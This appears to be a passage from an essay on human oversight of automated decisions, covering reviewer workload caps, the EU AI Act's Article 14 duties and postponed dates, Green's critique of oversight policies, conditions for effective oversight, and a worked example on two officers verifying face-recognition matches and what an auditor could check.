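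Zhang and colleagues set upper and lower limits on the human's share of the work, and their system learned which cases to hand over within those limits. It was more accurate than earlier methods on several image-classification tasks. Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and sends fewer cases when accuracy drops, instead of using a fixed cap. This would suit a reviewer who tires early one day and late the next. The system also did better than a method that ignored time. Both groups tested their systems on simulated experts, although Mou and colleagues took some of the accuracy curves from real people.

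A system like theirs needs prompt feedback on whether the reviewer was right. That feedback is unavailable for most agent actions, but planted tests could supply some of it. A team could, for example, give a reviewer a break after two missed tests instead of after a fixed number of requests. This seems worth trying, though with so few tests a good reviewer would sometimes get a break because of bad luck.

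A cap also needs a rule for requests that exceed it. In both of these systems the machine decides the extra cases itself, which is reasonable for labelling images when the machine is likely to be more accurate than a tired person. If an agent followed the same rule, its extra actions would be approved automatically at the busiest time of day. Making them wait for review is safer but slows the work, and managers under pressure for faster results, like commanders who want longer target lists, will be tempted to raise the cap instead of adding reviewers.

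A reviewer has more requests to check when they oversee several agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. If ten agents each send 50 requests a day, their shared reviewer receives 500, even if 50 is a sensible limit for each agent. The cap therefore has to apply to the total number of requests each person reviews, across all agents.

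## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

Organisations mostly choose how many decisions a reviewer must check, and how carefully. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, limits that freedom for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or identify people by their faces. The Act is a serious attempt to put into law what a human overseer must be able to do, though it does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and a general coding agent would not normally count as high-risk.

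### What Article 14 requires

The official text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
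- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar

Most of this amounts to a veto. A system could comply without waiting for anyone's approval, as long as somebody can step in.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. An organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver could therefore remove the second check in settings where a false match can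 lead to an arrest.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so it leaves room for AI agents. Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of an agent, while reviewing only overall patterns is too coarse. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour for the head of a research group. She sets rules beforehand on what it may do and when it must ask her, then inspects its records and revises the rules. They consider this arguably consistent with Article 14. That seems right if she can also stop the agent, but her rules do little to prevent actions she did not foresee.

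### Providers, deployers and the new dates

The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under *Article 26*, a deployer such as a hospital or police force must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

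None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national supervision were not ready.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
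| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company that installs a hiring system in November 2027 could use it for years without meeting Article 14. The 2026 law also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The stricter requirement that overseers be competent and trained remains.

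### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies, including the Commission's draft of the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The other policies assume that people can tell good output from bad, but Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts this.

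Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but typically to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Frequent overrides therefore don't by themselves show that oversight is good.

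Green also objects that oversight rules make flawed systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing because they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score, but a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence.

Oversight can also shift blame to the people at the end of the process, as it can with clinicians who follow AI advice. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer were disciplined. The investigators could have been more careful, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them a system that the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

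The evidence shows that people often fail at oversight, but not always. Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk tool's errors. The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer, because even a reviewer who corrected every false match could not settle whether the police should be scanning faces at all.

Green would therefore require institutions to justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show that people can oversee it. Developers would test this oversight in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does with surveillance technology.

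Requiring a test before launch is a better starting point than assuming that oversight works, but passing it would not be enough. Radiologists, for example, missed more of the same cancers in their ordinary work than in the laboratory. Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring how people use the system. That monitoring would be useful only if it measured how many errors people catch, because a count of overrides does not show which ones were right.

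### The case for the Act

The best defence of the Act is that it requires much more than a person's presence. The provider must design the system for oversight, and the deployer must choose competent people with the authority to act. Article 14 also directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so a provider cannot use human oversight to excuse selling an inaccurate system.

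*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the word "effectively" requires a provider to check whether its measures to raise awareness of automation bias work. If courts agree, a warning in the manual will not be enough to meet the duty.

A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice offers some precedent for looking beyond a person's formal powers. The case involved the credit-scoring company SCHUFA and a separate data-protection rule that restricts automated decisions. Under this ruling, Laux and Ruschemeier explain, a decision can count as automated if it is decisively based on a machine's score, even when a person has the power to decide otherwise.

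Article 14 does not set the share of errors an overseer must catch, and it does not explicitly require anyone to test overseers with the system before it goes on sale. The technical standards could add these requirements, but they are late. The Act gives a determined regulator good grounds to ask for proof that oversight works, but a company could still try to comply by providing only a training course and a stop button.

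### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. It requires the provider, who controls the interface and instructions, to enable overseers to be aware of this bias. But the deployer controls other causes of the bias, such as workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the deployer's duty to choose competent overseers should include making them aware of it.

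Even then, a violation would be difficult to prove. One wrong approval does not show automation bias, because a careful person might have made the same mistake. Researchers usually need many decisions or an experiment to detect a bias, and recreating a workplace for a court case would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the work and its records, including time stamps that suggest a lack of attention.

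Sometimes it is unclear which decision was right. In an example from other researchers, the provider of a hiring system promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised 80%, but the difference is only one person. An overseer who accepts the list may be deferring to the system or may reasonably think the process was fair.

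Awareness of automation bias may also do little good, since a warning did not stop students from following a wrong arrow in the augmented-reality experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier note that workload limits and other measures can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. They want the standards to refer to the latest research, and suggest that testing how prone a particular oversight arrangement is to the bias could be the "gold standard". Because of the cost, they doubt that lawmakers would require such tests for every high-risk system, but the requirement seems reasonable for systems that can lead to an arrest.

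A provider may also be able to avoid Article 14. The Act lets providers decide for themselves that some systems on the high-risk list pose no significant risk, for example because a system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. People who over-rely on such a system may let it influence them anyway.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a more precise account of what "effective" means. They propose that an overseer must meet four conditions:

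- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep their attention on the job.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

The first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for reducing the risk. It is therefore hard to justify blaming someone who lacks one of them, and that person is also a poor safeguard. The drone experiment fits this account, since Faas and colleagues found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt both less responsible and less knowledgeable.

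Sterz and colleagues also show how a safeguard can backfire. Making overseers justify their decisions may encourage them to pay attention, but if they have to file a report only when they override the system, they may accept output they doubt.

These conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight fails than for proving that it works. For example, an officer could have good photographs, plenty of time and good intentions, and still be bad at comparing strangers' faces. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because that depends on the setting.

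Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on this work and judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They break the overseer's task into questions that an organisation can investigate: whether the relevant information is available, whether overseers notice it and interpret it correctly, whether they are able to intervene, and whether any intervention would work in the time available.

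They also distinguish people who oversee individual outputs from those who look for patterns over weeks and those who enforce the rules. Someone who sees one case at a time may never notice that the system fails more often for one group. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises revealed unclear responsibilities but did not test whether the template reduces harm.

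### Two officers and one face match

In an invented example, police are authorised to search recorded footage from a station for ten suspects in one case. The footage contains 50,000 faces, including those of all ten suspects. The software flags eight of the suspects and 0.1% of everyone else, producing 58 alerts, 50 of them false. Two officers must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Both officers have causal power if either can block a match, but not if a supervisor routinely overrules them. For epistemic access, they need clear images and should know that only 14% of alerts are correct. Their self-control depends partly on how many alerts they check without a break. Their intentions may not fit the role if their superiors judge them by the number of arrests.

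Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. One officer alone would confirm 38% of all alerts, nearly three times the share that are right, which is close to the overestimate in London. How much the second officer helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each confirms a kind of match with probability $q$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their answers, the chance that both confirm it is

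$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

| Correlation between the officers' answers | False matches both confirm | True matches both confirm | Share of confirmed matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.5 | 6.5 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 6.8 | 41% |
| 1 (always the same) | 15 | 7.2 | 32% |

In the bottom row, the second officer adds nothing. Two officers who see the same cue are unlikely to be fully independent, even if they work in separate rooms. If the suspect and a passer-by look alike in a blurred image, both officers may make the same mistake. A high confidence score next to the photographs could also influence both. If the second officer can see the first one's answer, the correlation will probably rise further.

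Each officer may also check less carefully because the other will check too. Gaube and colleagues found this risk in their hiring case, where two people were formally responsible for oversight.

Article 14 requires the two people to verify the match "separately", but it does not require them to use different evidence. A police force could hide the score and the first officer's answer until the second officer has decided. It could also show the second officer the face from the footage beside several similar photographs, without revealing which one the software chose, which would be a harder test than asking whether two pictures match. Evidence from outside the image, such as whether the suspect was somewhere else at the time, would be even better.

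No arrangement of the two officers would recover the two suspects whom the software never flagged.

### What an auditor could ask for

Organisations often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An auditor should ask for records of individual decisions. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on Futurium, a forum hosted by the European Commission, suggests that an organisation should be able to show, months after a decision, what the reviewer saw, what confidence score appeared and which version of the model produced it.

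For the face matches, the records should also show when each officer opened the alert, when they answered, and whether they could see the other's answer. If the second confirmation regularly arrives two seconds after the first, the second officer is probably not comparing the faces. The auditor should look for cases in which an officer refused a match and was not overruled, since these show that officers can refuse matches in practice.

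The auditor cannot tell from records alone how many false matches the officers would catch, so the auditor should also ask for results from planted cases. Suppose the police add 100 known false matches, and each officer wrongly confirms 30. If their mistakes were independent, both officers would wrongly confirm about nine of the same matches, so the second officer would catch about 21 of the first officer's 30 mistakes. If both confirm the same 25, the correlation is about 0.76, and the second officer catches only five.

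The Act would help an auditor get some of this evidence. When the police use face matching on recorded footage, they must record each use in the police file and show the record to the supervisory authorities on request, except for sensitive operational data. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone, even where national law has waived the two-person rule. But deployers may delete the automatic logs after six months unless another law or the system's purpose requires longer, and a wrongful arrest case could take longer to reach court.

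Sometimes the auditor does not need a planted test. In the example, 50 of the 58 alerts are false, so if the officers confirmed nearly all of them, the check has failed.
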